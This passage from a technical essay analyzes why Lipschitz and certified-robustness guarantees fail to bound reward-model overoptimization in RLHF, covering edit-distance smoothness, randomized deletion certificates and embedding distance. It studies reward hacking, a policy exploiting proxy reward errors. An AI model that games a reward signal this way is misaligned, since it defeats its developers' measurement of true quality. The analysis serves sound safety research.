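- The reward error $e = \hat r - r$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in size on every labeled example.
- Every possible response lies within distance $\delta$ of a labeled example.

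Lipschitz constants add when functions are added or subtracted, as Luo and colleagues show for sums, so the error has constant $L + L_*$. Take any response $y$ and let $y_0$ be the nearest labeled example. Then

$$|e(y)| \le |e(y_0)| + |e(y) - e(y_0)| \le \varepsilon + (L+L_*)\,\delta = E.$$

The number $E$ bounds the uniform error, the largest error over all responses. Now let $\hat y$ be the response with the highest proxy reward and $y^*$ the one with the highest true reward. The loss from optimizing the proxy splits into three parts:

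$$r(y^*) - r(\hat y) = \underbrace{r(y^*) - \hat r(y^*)}_{\le E} + \underbrace{\hat r(y^*) - \hat r(\hat y)}_{\le 0} + \underbrace{\hat r(\hat y) - r(\hat y)}_{\le E} \le 2E.$$

The middle part cannot be positive because $\hat y$ has the highest proxy reward. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) gives the same proof for policies instead of single responses. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $L = L_* = 0.1$ and $\delta = 2$, the uniform error is at most 0.5, so the true reward of $\hat y$ is at most 1 below that of the best response. The factor of two is necessary. If two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0 but both have a proxy reward of 0.5, the uniform error is 0.5, and an optimizer may pick the response that is worse by 1.

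The guarantee holds however hard one optimizes. Average error can rise by at most $2E$ between any two policies, so when $E = 0.5$, a policy whose proxy reward has risen by 3 points has gained at least 2 points of true reward. Overoptimization could still occur, but true reward could fall by at most one point while proxy reward was rising.

Several published results start directly from uniform error. Mroueh assumes it for best-of-n, together with a proxy reward that is sub-Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ under the reference policy, and proves

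$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\Big(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\Big)} + 2E\Big(n^{-\frac{1}{n-1}} - n^{-\frac{n}{n-1}}\Big).$$

The last bracket limits the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. This limit is 0.78 for $n = 16$, so with $\sigma = 1$ and $E = 0.5$ the true reward rises by at most 2.7. Because this is only an upper bound, it doesn't rule out a loss. Mroueh also gives a lower bound for proxies whose upper tail is at least as heavy as a normal distribution's. In that case, the gain in true reward grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$, minus the same error term. For learning from verbal feedback, *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) finds that a uniform reward error of $\delta$ adds as much as $2\delta$ of loss per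 step, or 100 points over 1,000 steps when $\delta = 0.05$.

A uniform bound on the proxy's error is a strong assumption. In the riddle from Gao and colleagues' experiment, the proxy scored "A sponge" 0.25 below its gold score and the muddled sentence about a tornado 1.24 above its gold score. The two errors differ by 1.49, so no uniform bound below 0.74 can hold, even after adding the best constant to every proxy score.

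Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, show which errors matter most. For any proxy on any set of options, they prove

$$r(y^*) - r(\hat y) \le \inf_y \Big( [r(y^*) - r(y)] + [r(y) - \hat r(y)] \Big) + \sup_y \big(\hat r(y) - r(y)\big).$$

The first term is small if at least one good response gets a fair score, but the second is small only if no response gets a score far above its true value. A proxy could score every other response correctly and still fail completely if it overestimates one worthless response enough to rank it highest. Buckman and colleagues expect this to be common, because most tasks have many more bad options than good ones and too little data to determine the value of most of them.

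### A million examples cannot cover the space

The fourth premise, that labeled examples lie near every response, fails by an enormous margin. Consider responses of exactly 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and substitutions only. A response then lies within distance $\delta$ of an example if the two agree in at least $100 - \delta$ positions. The number of responses within that distance is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\delta} \binom{100}{i}\, 49{,}999^{\,i}.$$

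Dividing by the $50{,}000^{100}$ possible responses gives the share that one example covers. A million examples cover at most a million times as much, and less if their neighborhoods overlap.

| Distance $\delta$ | Positions that must agree | Share covered by one example | Most that a million examples can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | 2 in a million | everything, if overlaps are small |
| 97 | 3 | 1.3 in a billion | 0.13% |
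| 90 | 10 | $2 \times 10^{-34}$ | $2 \times 10^{-28}$ |
| 50 | 50 | $10^{-206}$ | $10^{-200}$ |

A million examples therefore cannot cover the space unless $\delta$ is at least 98. Even with insertions and deletions, $\delta$ must be at least 96, because two 100-token texts at most 95 edits apart share a subsequence of at least five tokens, and under 2% of all responses share one that long with any of the million examples. To reach $\delta = 5$ with substitutions alone, people would have to label more than $10^{438}$ responses. Assuming a million labels for one prompt is already generous, since InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt.

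At $\delta = 98$ the guarantee is useless for any choice of constants. Any two 100-token responses are at most 100 substitutions apart, so the second premise alone implies that their true rewards differ by at most $100L_*$. The covering argument gives a weaker bound on the loss, $2\varepsilon + 196(L + L_*)$. Labeled data can improve on $100L_*$ only if $\delta$ is below $50L_*/(L+L_*)$, which is 25 when the two constants are equal and never more than 50.

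Could an optimizer avoid the uncovered regions instead? Buckman and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means maximizing a score minus a penalty for uncertainty. Under the Lipschitz premises, the uncertainty about a response at distance $d(y)$ from the nearest labeled example is $\varepsilon + (L+L_*)\,d(y)$. If $\tilde y$ maximizes the penalized score, then

$$r(y^*) - r(\tilde y) \le 2\varepsilon + 2(L+L_*)\,d(y^*),$$

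so examples need to lie close only to the best response, not to every response. But this protection comes at a high price. Moving away from a labeled example raises the proxy reward by at most $L$ per edit and raises the penalty by $L + L_*$ per edit, so the penalized score always falls. Its maximum is always a labeled example. Smoothness alone never justifies leaving the data, and a pessimistic optimizer that relied on it would simply return a response that people had already judged. In a related result, Buckman and colleagues find that a strong enough penalty for departing from the data turns their method into pure imitation.

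### Restricting the argument to plausible text

Nearly all of the $10^{470}$ strings are gibberish that no sensible policy would produce, so the examples need to cover only plausible text, but that is still a very large set. If the same ten tokens are plausible at each position, whatever came before, there are $10^{100}$ plausible responses, and the same calculation shows that a million examples can't cover them unless $\delta$ is at least 73. With only two plausible tokens at each position, $\delta$ must be at least 27, which is still too large for a useful bound if the proxy and the true reward have equal constants.

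The choices that make up real text depend on one another, and plausible texts may cluster more tightly than this calculation implies. But they cluster mainly by meaning. Two good answers to the same question can share almost no wording, so they may be dozens of edits apart. They might be close under a distance between embeddings, the vectors that a network computes from texts, but assuming Lipschitz continuity under that distance is a different premise from assuming it under edit distance.

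The reply also gives up the most attractive part of the guarantee, because it protects a policy only while the policy produces plausible text. Optimization can push the policy toward implausible text if that text scores higher, and a KL penalty discourages this without ruling it out. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) shows the same dependence for a distance between reward functions that averages over a chosen distribution of situations. Changing a reward outside that distribution doesn't affect the average but can cause arbitrarily large losses. A Lipschitz assumption restores a bound, with an extra term for how far the policy's situations are from the chosen distribution.

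Staying close to the reference policy is not enough alone either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a small change in policy can concentrate probability on a scoring error that was already nearby. A claim about the text a policy is likely to produce depends on the average error on such text and on how much the policy's probabilities have shifted.

### One edit can reverse the quality of a response

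Even perfect coverage would leave the second premise, that the true reward changes little per edit. It fails on ordinary text:

| Original | After one edit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not mix bleach and ammonia." | "Do mix bleach and ammonia." | The advice produces toxic gas. |
| "Give the child 5 mg." | "Give the child 50 mg." | The dose is ten times too high. |
| $n^2 - 1 = (n-1)(n+1)$ | $n^2 + 1 = (n-1)(n+1)$ | A step in a proof becomes false. |
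| `i < n` in a loop over an array | `i <= n` | The program reads past the end of the array. |

Deleting the "not" removes one word, and each of the other changes takes a single character. Most edits change the reward far less, but a Lipschitz constant has to cover the worst one. If the dose error lowers the reward by 8 points on a 10-point scale, $L_*$ is at least 8. The covering argument then allows a loss of more than 16 points even if every response is within one edit of a labeled example, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 10 points. A labeler may overlook a changed sign and mistakenly give both versions the same grade, but the true reward still changes just as sharply between them.

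A developer could still force the proxy to be smooth, but then it must be inaccurate. Let $a$ and $b$ be one edit apart, with $r(a) - r(b) = D$, and let the proxy have constant $L < D$. Then

$$e(b) - e(a) = D - \big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) \ge D - L.$$

The proxy's signed errors on $a$ and $b$ differ by at least $D - L$, so at least one of them is $(D-L)/2$ or more in size. For $D = 8$ and $L = 1$, that is an error of at least 3.5, which no amount of training data can remove. Adding a constant to the proxy can shift error from one text to the other, but the two signed errors still differ by at least 7. Conversely, a proxy whose error is at most $E$ on every text must have a Lipschitz constant of at least $D - 2E$, which is 7 when $D = 8$ and $E = 0.5$.

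Such a proxy can still rank $a$ above $b$, but it can misrank them against other responses. Suppose $a$ is worth 9 and $b$ is worth 1, and the proxy scores them 5.5 and 4.5. A harmless but unhelpful response worth 3, scored correctly, now ranks below the dangerous response $b$. A good response worth 7, also scored correctly, ranks above the best response $a$. More generally, any accurately scored response worth between 1 and 4.5 ranks wrongly below $b$, and any worth between 5.5 and 9 ranks wrongly above $a$.

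### Smoothness and accuracy

The same conflict arises in image classification. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes that any classifier that fits two very close training examples from different classes must have a large Lipschitz constant. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance aligned with a task if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. If the distance is misaligned, no radius of robustness is right, because a model with a small radius can still change its answer when nothing important has changed, and a model with a larger radius keeps its answer even when the correct one has changed.

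Tramèr and colleagues showed the second failure on handwritten digits. They altered images slightly until people read a different digit, then tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% against changes of that size. The model's labels matched people's on only 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same under changes that should have altered it.

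Edit distance is poorly aligned with text quality. Deleting "not" is one edit, while a faithful paraphrase may take thirty. Edit distances are whole numbers, so one edit is the smallest radius a smoothness assumption can use. Even at that radius, a model that gives the bleach sentence the same verdict after any one edit is wrong about the version without "not". Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. A distance that made the true reward smooth would therefore already contain much of the judgment that the reward model is supposed to learn.

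There is a serious counterargument. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that smoothness and accuracy are compatible whenever different classes lie at least $2r$ apart. For two classes $X^+$ and $X^-$, they use

$$f(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, X^-) - \text{dist}(x, X^+)}{2r}.$$

This function has a local Lipschitz constant of $1/r$, and its sign is correct everywhere within $r$ of an example. Yang and colleagues then measured four image datasets and found that the classes are well separated, except for a few duplicates and noisy images. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual size of an attack. They conclude that the observed tradeoff comes from current training methods and not from the task.

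Their theorem holds for any metric, so it applies to text too, but they did not measure text datasets. A collection of human-written answers might well pass the test, because few collections contain both a correct dose and the same sentence with an extra zero. A smooth reward model could then be perfectly accurate on the collection but still wrong about the sentence with the extra zero, and an optimizer searches over all text, not just the collection. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem in their digits, where some very robust features predict the dataset's labels but not what people see in altered images.

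### Edit distance in a recent proof

Some recent theory assumes a milder form of smoothness under edit distance. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) train a small language model on problems that it always fails. A stronger model rewrites each failed attempt into a correct one with as few edits as possible, and the small model learns from the corrections. Their analysis has to account for the mismatch between the corrected text the small model learns from and its own text, which it must later continue.

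They define the optimality gap of a next token as the reward that one forfeits by choosing it instead of the best available token. Their assumption is that the gap, averaged over the policy's choice of next token, changes by at most $\eta$ for each insertion or deletion in the preceding text, so a substitution counts as two edits. With at most $H$ tokens per response and an average of $m$ edits per correction, the best policy during training falls short of the optimum by at most

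$$H\,\Delta_{\max}\,(\text{fitting error}) + \eta\, m\, H,$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible gap. The second term does not shrink with more training, only with smaller edits. If corrections rewrite the whole response, it grows with $H^2$ and the bound becomes useless, because total reward in their model is at most $H$.

This condition is weaker than requiring the true reward to be Lipschitz. A wrong sign early in a proof lowers the best reward still achievable, but it does so for every next token, so the gap between tokens may hardly change. The condition is still restrictive, even with averaging over tokens. For example, "mix" is the right continuation after "Do not" but a dangerous one after "Do". A policy that writes "mix" in both cases has a gap that changes sharply with one edit, and the assumption has to hold for every policy in the class. Deshmukh and colleagues note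 that their proof needs $\eta$ only for the pairs of texts it compares. Those pairs come from a failed attempt and its minimal correction, where a few edits decide whether an answer is right.

The constant $\eta$ also has to be small. With 1,000 tokens and 20 edits per correction, the second term is below the trivial limit of 1,000 only if $\eta$ is under 0.05. The experiments give a single reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer, which lowers the trivial limit to 1, so $\eta$ would have to be under 0.00005. Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to the model with a reward for every token. In their experiments, larger rewrites made training worse, with accuracy on held-out problems falling from 91.6% to 80.7%. This supports the predicted role of edit size but doesn't show that $\eta$ is small.

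*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) measures the distance between two contexts by how much the model's next-token probabilities differ, rather than by counting edits, and assumes that the value of a continuation is Lipschitz in that distance. Tests with slightly altered contexts support the assumption, but value in those tests is the model's own log-likelihood, which comes from the same probabilities as the distance. The paper warns that the assumption may fail for more arbitrary or discontinuous rewards.

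## What certified robustness has proved about text models

Researchers in certified robustness try to prove that no small edit to a text can change a model's output on it. Most of this work concerns classifiers such as spam filters, which attackers may try to evade by changing a few words in a message. The proof yields a certified radius, a number of edits within which the model's decision cannot change. If a spam filter labels an email as spam with a certified radius of three, it will still do so after any combination of up to three insertions, deletions or substitutions. Researchers compute these radii by tracking intervals through the network, by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers, or by averaging its output over random deletions.

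### Interval bound propagation

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues certified text classifiers in 2019 by giving each word a small set of allowed synonyms. The network represents each word as an embedding vector, so a word's synonyms give a range for each coordinate. Interval bound propagation passes these ranges, rather than single numbers, through the network.

Suppose the first coordinate lies between 0.5 and 1.0 for all synonyms of "good", and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. A unit in the next layer computes $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.1$. Its lowest possible value is 0.7, from the lowest $x_1$ and the highest $x_2$, and its highest is 1.9. Repeating this step through every layer gives a range for the predicted class's lead over each other class. If the lead is positive over the whole range, no combination of synonyms can change the decision. For a 100-word text with five options per word, one calculation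 covers about $10^{70}$ texts. The ranges also include vectors that belong to no synonym, so the method can fail to certify a safe text.

Synonyms are supposed to preserve meaning, so this kind of stability need not conflict with accuracy. But a policy in training can write any token, and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* explains that the method breaks down when any token may replace any other. Each position's range then has to span the whole vocabulary. The ranges allow every position to change at once, even though only one does, so together they contain every text of the same length. A certificate would require the model to give all of those texts the same label. Intervals also need inputs of fixed length, which rules out insertions and deletions.

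One workaround runs the first layers separately on every text that is one edit away, then merges the results into ranges. For short news articles and single-character edits, that means up to 85,686 texts per article. The workaround took 31.5 seconds per article, while running the whole model on all those texts took 29.1 seconds and gave the exact answer. Two edits would produce up to about four billion texts, too many for either approach.

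### Multiplying the constants of the layers

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* introduces a faster method, LipsLev, which computes a Lipschitz constant under edit distance for convolutional classifiers. These networks slide a small window of weights along the text. Their inner layers turn one sequence of vectors into another, so for these layers LipsLev uses the ERP distance, an edit distance for sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them.

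Under this distance every layer has its own Lipschitz constant, and the constant of the whole network is at most their product:

$$G = \|w_y - w_{\hat y}\| \cdot \prod_i M(K^{(i)}) \cdot M(E), \qquad \text{certified radius} = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{margin}}{G} \right\rfloor.$$

The first factor measures how much the output layer's weights differ between the predicted class $y$ and a rival $\hat y$. $M(K^{(i)})$ adds up the sizes of the weight matrices in the window of layer $i$, and $M(E)$ is the largest change that one edit can cause in the embeddings. The margin is the lead of $y$ over $\hat y$, and the certified radius is the smallest radius across all rivals. If the three factors are 0.5, 3 and 2, one edit changes the margin by at most 3. A margin of 7 then gives a certified radius of 2, because two edits leave a lead of at least 1 but three might reverse it.

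Ordinary training makes $G$ far too large. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, classifiers trained without constraints reached 86% to 89% accuracy, but $G$ ranged from 129 to 2,850 depending on the norm. LipsLev could not certify a single sentence for these classifiers. Dividing each layer by its own constant reduces $G$ to 1. With this change, accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%, compared with about 56% for always guessing the more common class, and LipsLev certified 7% to 11% of the sentences against one edit.

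The table gives the main results. For each dataset, it uses the norm with the most certified texts at one edit. Verified accuracy is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly. The exact figures come from trying every possible edit.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Exact accuracy under one character edit | Verified, one edit | Verified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
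| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

The gap between the exact and verified figures at one edit shows how loose the product of constants can be. On IMDB, the interval workaround verified 61.50%, almost twice as much as LipsLev, but it took 138 seconds per review, compared with 0.005 for LipsLev.

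Each edit affects a single character, so a radius of two does not cover replacing "good" with "bad", which takes three edits. The models are also small, with one convolutional layer of at most 150,000 weights. The gold reward model of Gao and colleagues has about 40,000 times as many parameters. Extending LipsLev to transformers would require a Lipschitz constant for the tokenizer, which can split a misspelled word quite differently from the correct spelling. Standard self-attention also has no global Lipschitz constant. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues discuss only LipsLev in the part on certified robustness in language models.

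### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz constants

A transformer can be modified so that it has a Lipschitz constant. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalization, rescaled self-attention and limited how much each block can add to its input. They also capped the size of the weight matrices after every training step. The resulting language model has a known Lipschitz constant throughout training.

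At small scale this worked well. A model with 2 million parameters and a constant below 2 predicted the next symbol in Shakespeare's plays correctly 60% of the time, and its loss was lower than that of a larger unconstrained model, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the comparison model may not have been well tuned. Results for a model with 145 million parameters on web text were much worse:

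| Model | Lipschitz constant at most | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Tightly constrained | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Loosely constrained | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Very loosely constrained | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and a bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to guarantee anything in practice. The true constant may be far smaller, because the method multiplies the worst cases for each layer, and these probably never occur together. On one large batch of text, the largest internal activation was 160 in the model with the $10^{264}$ bound, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. But activations could still be large on the unusual text that an optimizer may find.

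Even a Lipschitz constant of 10 would not give a certified radius measured in edits. Newhouse and colleagues define the distance between two inputs as the largest difference between their embeddings at any token position, and they cap every embedding at size 1. Replacing one token or all of them therefore moves the input by at most 2, so the bound is the same for a single substitution as for a complete rewrite. This distance also doesn't cover insertions and deletions, which change the number of positions.

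### Certificates from random deletion

Randomized smoothing works for a network of any size or design, because the proof uses only the network's outputs. For text, the smoothed classifier deletes each word independently with probability $p$ and runs the original classifier on what remains. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the most frequent label. RS-Del, a malware detector from 2023, introduced smoothing by random deletion, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text with any number of classes.

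The proof compares two texts that differ by $k$ edits. It applies the same random deletions to the words they share, and either deletes or keeps both a word and its substitute. With probability $p^k$, every inserted, removed or substituted word is deleted and the remaining texts are identical. So the share of votes for any label can differ by at most $1 - p^k$. An attack can lower the leading label's share and raise the runner-up's by at most that much each, so the decision is safe if the original lead is more than twice $1 - p^k$. With $p = 0.9$ and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the lead is 0.8. Four edits can remove at most 0.69 of it, but five could remove 0.82, so the certified radius is 4.

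Even if all votes agree, the lead is 1, so $p^k$ must be at least one half. The largest possible radius is therefore 3 words at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%. Huang and colleagues tested all three rates with RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019. The table shows the rate they highlight for each dataset.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Deletion rate | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
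|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 94.84% | 93.33% | 80% | 2 words | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 90% | 2 words | 6 |
| Spam-assassin (email) | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 90% | 6 words | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 90% | 6 words | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 94.22% | 92.07% | 95% | 8 words | 13 |

These results are much stronger than LipsLev's, and they hold for a real transformer with little loss of accuracy. But the guarantees are statistical, with 95% confidence, and each text requires 5,000 runs of the model. A radius of 8 words on SatNews covers at least $10^{54}$ different texts, while a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{1809}$ texts of the same length as the original.

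Spam and unreliable news are easy to recognize from a tenth of their words because clues occur throughout the text. Film reviews have a smaller radius and lose more accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a review's sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not".

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the deletion rate rise with the length of the text, so that about the same number of words remains in every long text. Across four datasets, its methods raised the average certified radius by more than 50%. Yelp is the closest of the datasets here to reward modelling, because the classifier must sort reviews into five grades. Without smoothing, RoBERTa graded 69% of the reviews correctly. With the three deletion methods, accuracy was between 56% and 59%, and the average certified radius was at most 0.99 words. That average counts misgraded reviews as zero,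 so the best method's average radius on correctly graded reviews was about 1.7 words, in reviews that averaged 134 words.

Related methods certify less. RanMASK, which replaces words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them, covers only substitutions, so a single inserted word voids its certificate. Text-CRS, from 2024, combines smoothing with reordering and embedding noise to cover synonyms, insertions, deletions and changes of word order. But Huang and colleagues calculated in *CERT-ED* that Text-CRS's guarantees under edit distance have a radius of zero for any text longer than two words.

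### Smoothing a reward

The deletion argument carries over to reward models. Clip or rescale the proxy reward to lie between 0 and 1, delete each token with probability $p$, and average the scores of what remains. Call this average $\bar r(y)$. If $y$ and $y'$ are $k$ edits apart, what remains of them is identical with probability $p^k$, and otherwise the two scores differ by at most 1. Therefore

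$$|\bar r(y) - \bar r(y')| \le 1 - p^k.$$

| Deletion rate $p$ | Tokens left of 300 | 1 edit | 5 edits | 20 edits | 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.87 |

The bound holds for every pair of texts, including gibberish, and for reward models of any size. A developer can therefore give any proxy reward a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 per edit without retraining it or examining its weights. This satisfies the covering argument's first premise, that the proxy is Lipschitz, but not its premises about the true reward and the labeled examples.

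The drawback is that the averaged reward hardly depends on details. With $p = 0.9$, the "not" in "Do not mix bleach and ammonia" remains in only a tenth of the samples. In the other nine tenths, the reward model receives the same fragments as it would from the sentence without "not". The two averages therefore differ by at most 0.1, however well the original model distinguishes the two sentences. The real difference is probably much smaller, because a fragment such as "not and" contains no information about the danger. The words "not", "mix", "bleach" and "ammonia" all remain in only one sample out of 10,000, so a run of 5,000 samples will probably contain no such fragment.

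On a ten-point scale, a deletion rate of $p = 0.9$ gives a Lipschitz constant of 1. In the dosing example, any proxy with that constant is off by at least 3.5 points on either the correct or the incorrect version. A lower deletion rate preserves more detail but weakens the guarantee. At $p = 0.5$, one edit may move the score by half its range.

Averaging also takes a lot of compute. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, estimating the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 samples. At $p = 0.9$ each sample has a tenth of the tokens, so scoring each response the policy produces during training means processing about 1,800 times as many tokens as the response contains. A developer could train a second network to predict the average in one pass, but the guarantee would not cover that network's errors.

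### Certificates for large language models and reward models

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) adapts smoothing to large language models to certify whether a model treats a prompt as safe or harmful. It separates the tokens that carry meaning from those that provide structure, and keeps a random $k$ of the $N$ meaningful tokens in each sample. An attack on $r$ meaningful tokens has no effect on a sample that includes none of them. With $N = 100$, $k = 10$ and $r = 5$, a sample has a 58% chance of excluding all the attacked tokens, close to the 59% under independent deletion at $p = 0.9$. This argument gives no certificate for a model that receives the whole prompt. The paper also describes the same tradeoff, in which keeping fewer tokens enlarges the potential radius but makes the prompt harder to classify.

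*CluCERT* (2025) criticizes random masking for destroying grammar and meaning, and filters the text before smoothing it. Its certified radius therefore counts edits to the filtered text, not the original. The amount of computation required is a problem for all of these methods. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) says smoothing usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which it considers impractical for large models, and studies how much of the certified radius remains with fewer samples.

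All of these results concern a model's choice between labels. As of December 2026 there seems to be no published certificate that limits how far edits to a response can move the score from a reward model or from a language model acting as judge. Work on the robustness of reward models relies instead on tests, which can't rule out failures on edits that nobody tried. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrites inputs in ways that should not change the ranking of responses, and finds that the accuracy of leading reward models can fall well below chance. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores helped, and when used for alignment, the more robust models won up to 59% of comparisons with a standard one. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacks reward models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, for instance by swapping tokens in a rejected response and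 checking whether its score rises.

One certificate for reward models does exist, but it covers changes to the model's weights. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider training in which the policy writes several responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and training makes a response likelier if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A wrong sign therefore pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The reward model's last layer is linear, so one can calculate exactly how far its weight vector must move before the sign of response $j$ could flip:

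$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|},$$

where $A_j$ is the advantage, $h_j$ the vector that the last layer receives for response $j$, and $\bar h$ the group's average vector. Like LipsLev's radius, this is a margin divided by a sensitivity. A response with an advantage of 0.5 whose vector is 10 units from the average has a radius of 0.05.

Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the response in the example keeps 60% of its influence on training, while the multiplier reverses the influence of any response with a radius below 0.02. The calculation needs no extra reward models or access to the reward model's training data. SignCert-PO had a higher win rate than ensembles and other defenses in most settings on summarization and general instructions, as judged by a gold reward model.

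The certificate holds every layer but the last fixed. If those layers produce almost the same vector for a correct dose and a tenfold overdose, both responses get almost the same score for any nearby setting of the last layer. Ono and colleagues considered changes to all the weights, but their radius for that case is only a first-order approximation, and computing it took too much memory even for fairly small reward models. A large radius does not mean the sign is right, since a reward model can be wrong by a wide margin.

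### The distance an optimizer can travel

Certificates for text classifiers guard against an attacker who starts from a given text and must keep most of it. A spammer, for example, wants the message to remain readable. An optimized policy writes each response from scratch. Two 300-token answers to the same prompt may well be 200 edits apart, while the largest median certified radius in the *CERT-ED* experiments was 8 words, or 2% of the text.

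More smoothing does not close this gap. Certifying a radius of 200 edits would require a deletion rate of at least 99.65% even if every vote agreed. That rate would leave about one token of a 300-token response. Chaining certificates through intermediate texts does not help either. At $p = 0.9$, adding up the single-edit limits along a path of 200 edits allows a total change of 20, while the direct bound allows a change of 1, which is the whole range of the score.

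A certificate applies to bad responses as well as good ones. If a reward model gives a worthless answer a high score and the certified radius around it is 8, every version of that answer within eight edits is also rated favourably. An optimizer that finds the answer can then use any of these versions.

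## Smoothness in embeddings and in meaning

Under edit distance, a faithful paraphrase can be far from the original response, while a version that multiplies a drug dose by ten can be very close. Embeddings seem to offer a distance based on meaning instead, because texts with similar meanings often get similar vectors. If rewards changed only gradually with the embedding, the covering argument could use embedding distance, and thousands of paraphrases might count as nearly the same point.

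### The last layer is Lipschitz by construction

For the proxy reward, this kind of smoothness needs no assumption. The final linear layer computes $\hat r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b$, where $h$ is the last embedding and $w$ a vector of weights. For two responses $a$ and $b'$ to the same prompt,

$$|\hat r(a) - \hat r(b')| = |w^\top (h(a) - h(b'))| \le \|w\| \cdot \|h(a) - h(b')\|.$$

The Lipschitz constant is the length of $w$, because the Lipschitz constant of any linear map is its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021, *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*). If $\|w\| = 2$, two responses whose embeddings are 0.3 apart have scores at most 0.6 apart. The bound holds for both gibberish and sensible text, and for networks of any size.

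We learn little from the smoothness constant because the distance comes from the reward model itself. If we defined the distance between two responses as the difference between their scores, every reward model would have a constant of 1, however bad it was. The scale of the embeddings is also arbitrary. Doubling every embedding and halving $w$ halves the constant without changing any score.

The linear layer doesn't affect which texts end up close together in the embedding space, which is what matters. A single edit can move the embedding a long way. If deleting a comma moves it by 4, a weight vector of length 2 allows the score to change by as much as 8.

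The opposite failure, in which texts with very different rewards have nearby embeddings, is worse. Suppose the embeddings of a correct dose and a tenfold overdose are 0.01 apart, while their true rewards differ by 8. With $\|w\| = 2$, the scores differ by at most 0.02, so at least one is off by at least 3.99. The true reward then has a Lipschitz constant of at least 800 under embedding distance. If the two embeddings coincide, it has no finite constant, whereas under edit distance every reward on texts of limited length has one.

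In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study the case where different responses have identical embeddings. The reward model must then give those responses equal scores and predict a 50% preference between them, whatever people actually prefer. They split the reward model's excess training loss into an embedding loss, which comes from merging responses that people distinguish, and an agreement cost, which comes from pooled preferences that no single set of scores can express. For example, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. Matching each preference requires a score difference of $\log 2$, about 0.69, so the three differences would have to sum to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always sum to zero.

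A finer embedding merges fewer responses but exposes more of these cycles. In experiments on preferences about jokes and kinds of sushi, adding dimensions lowered the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

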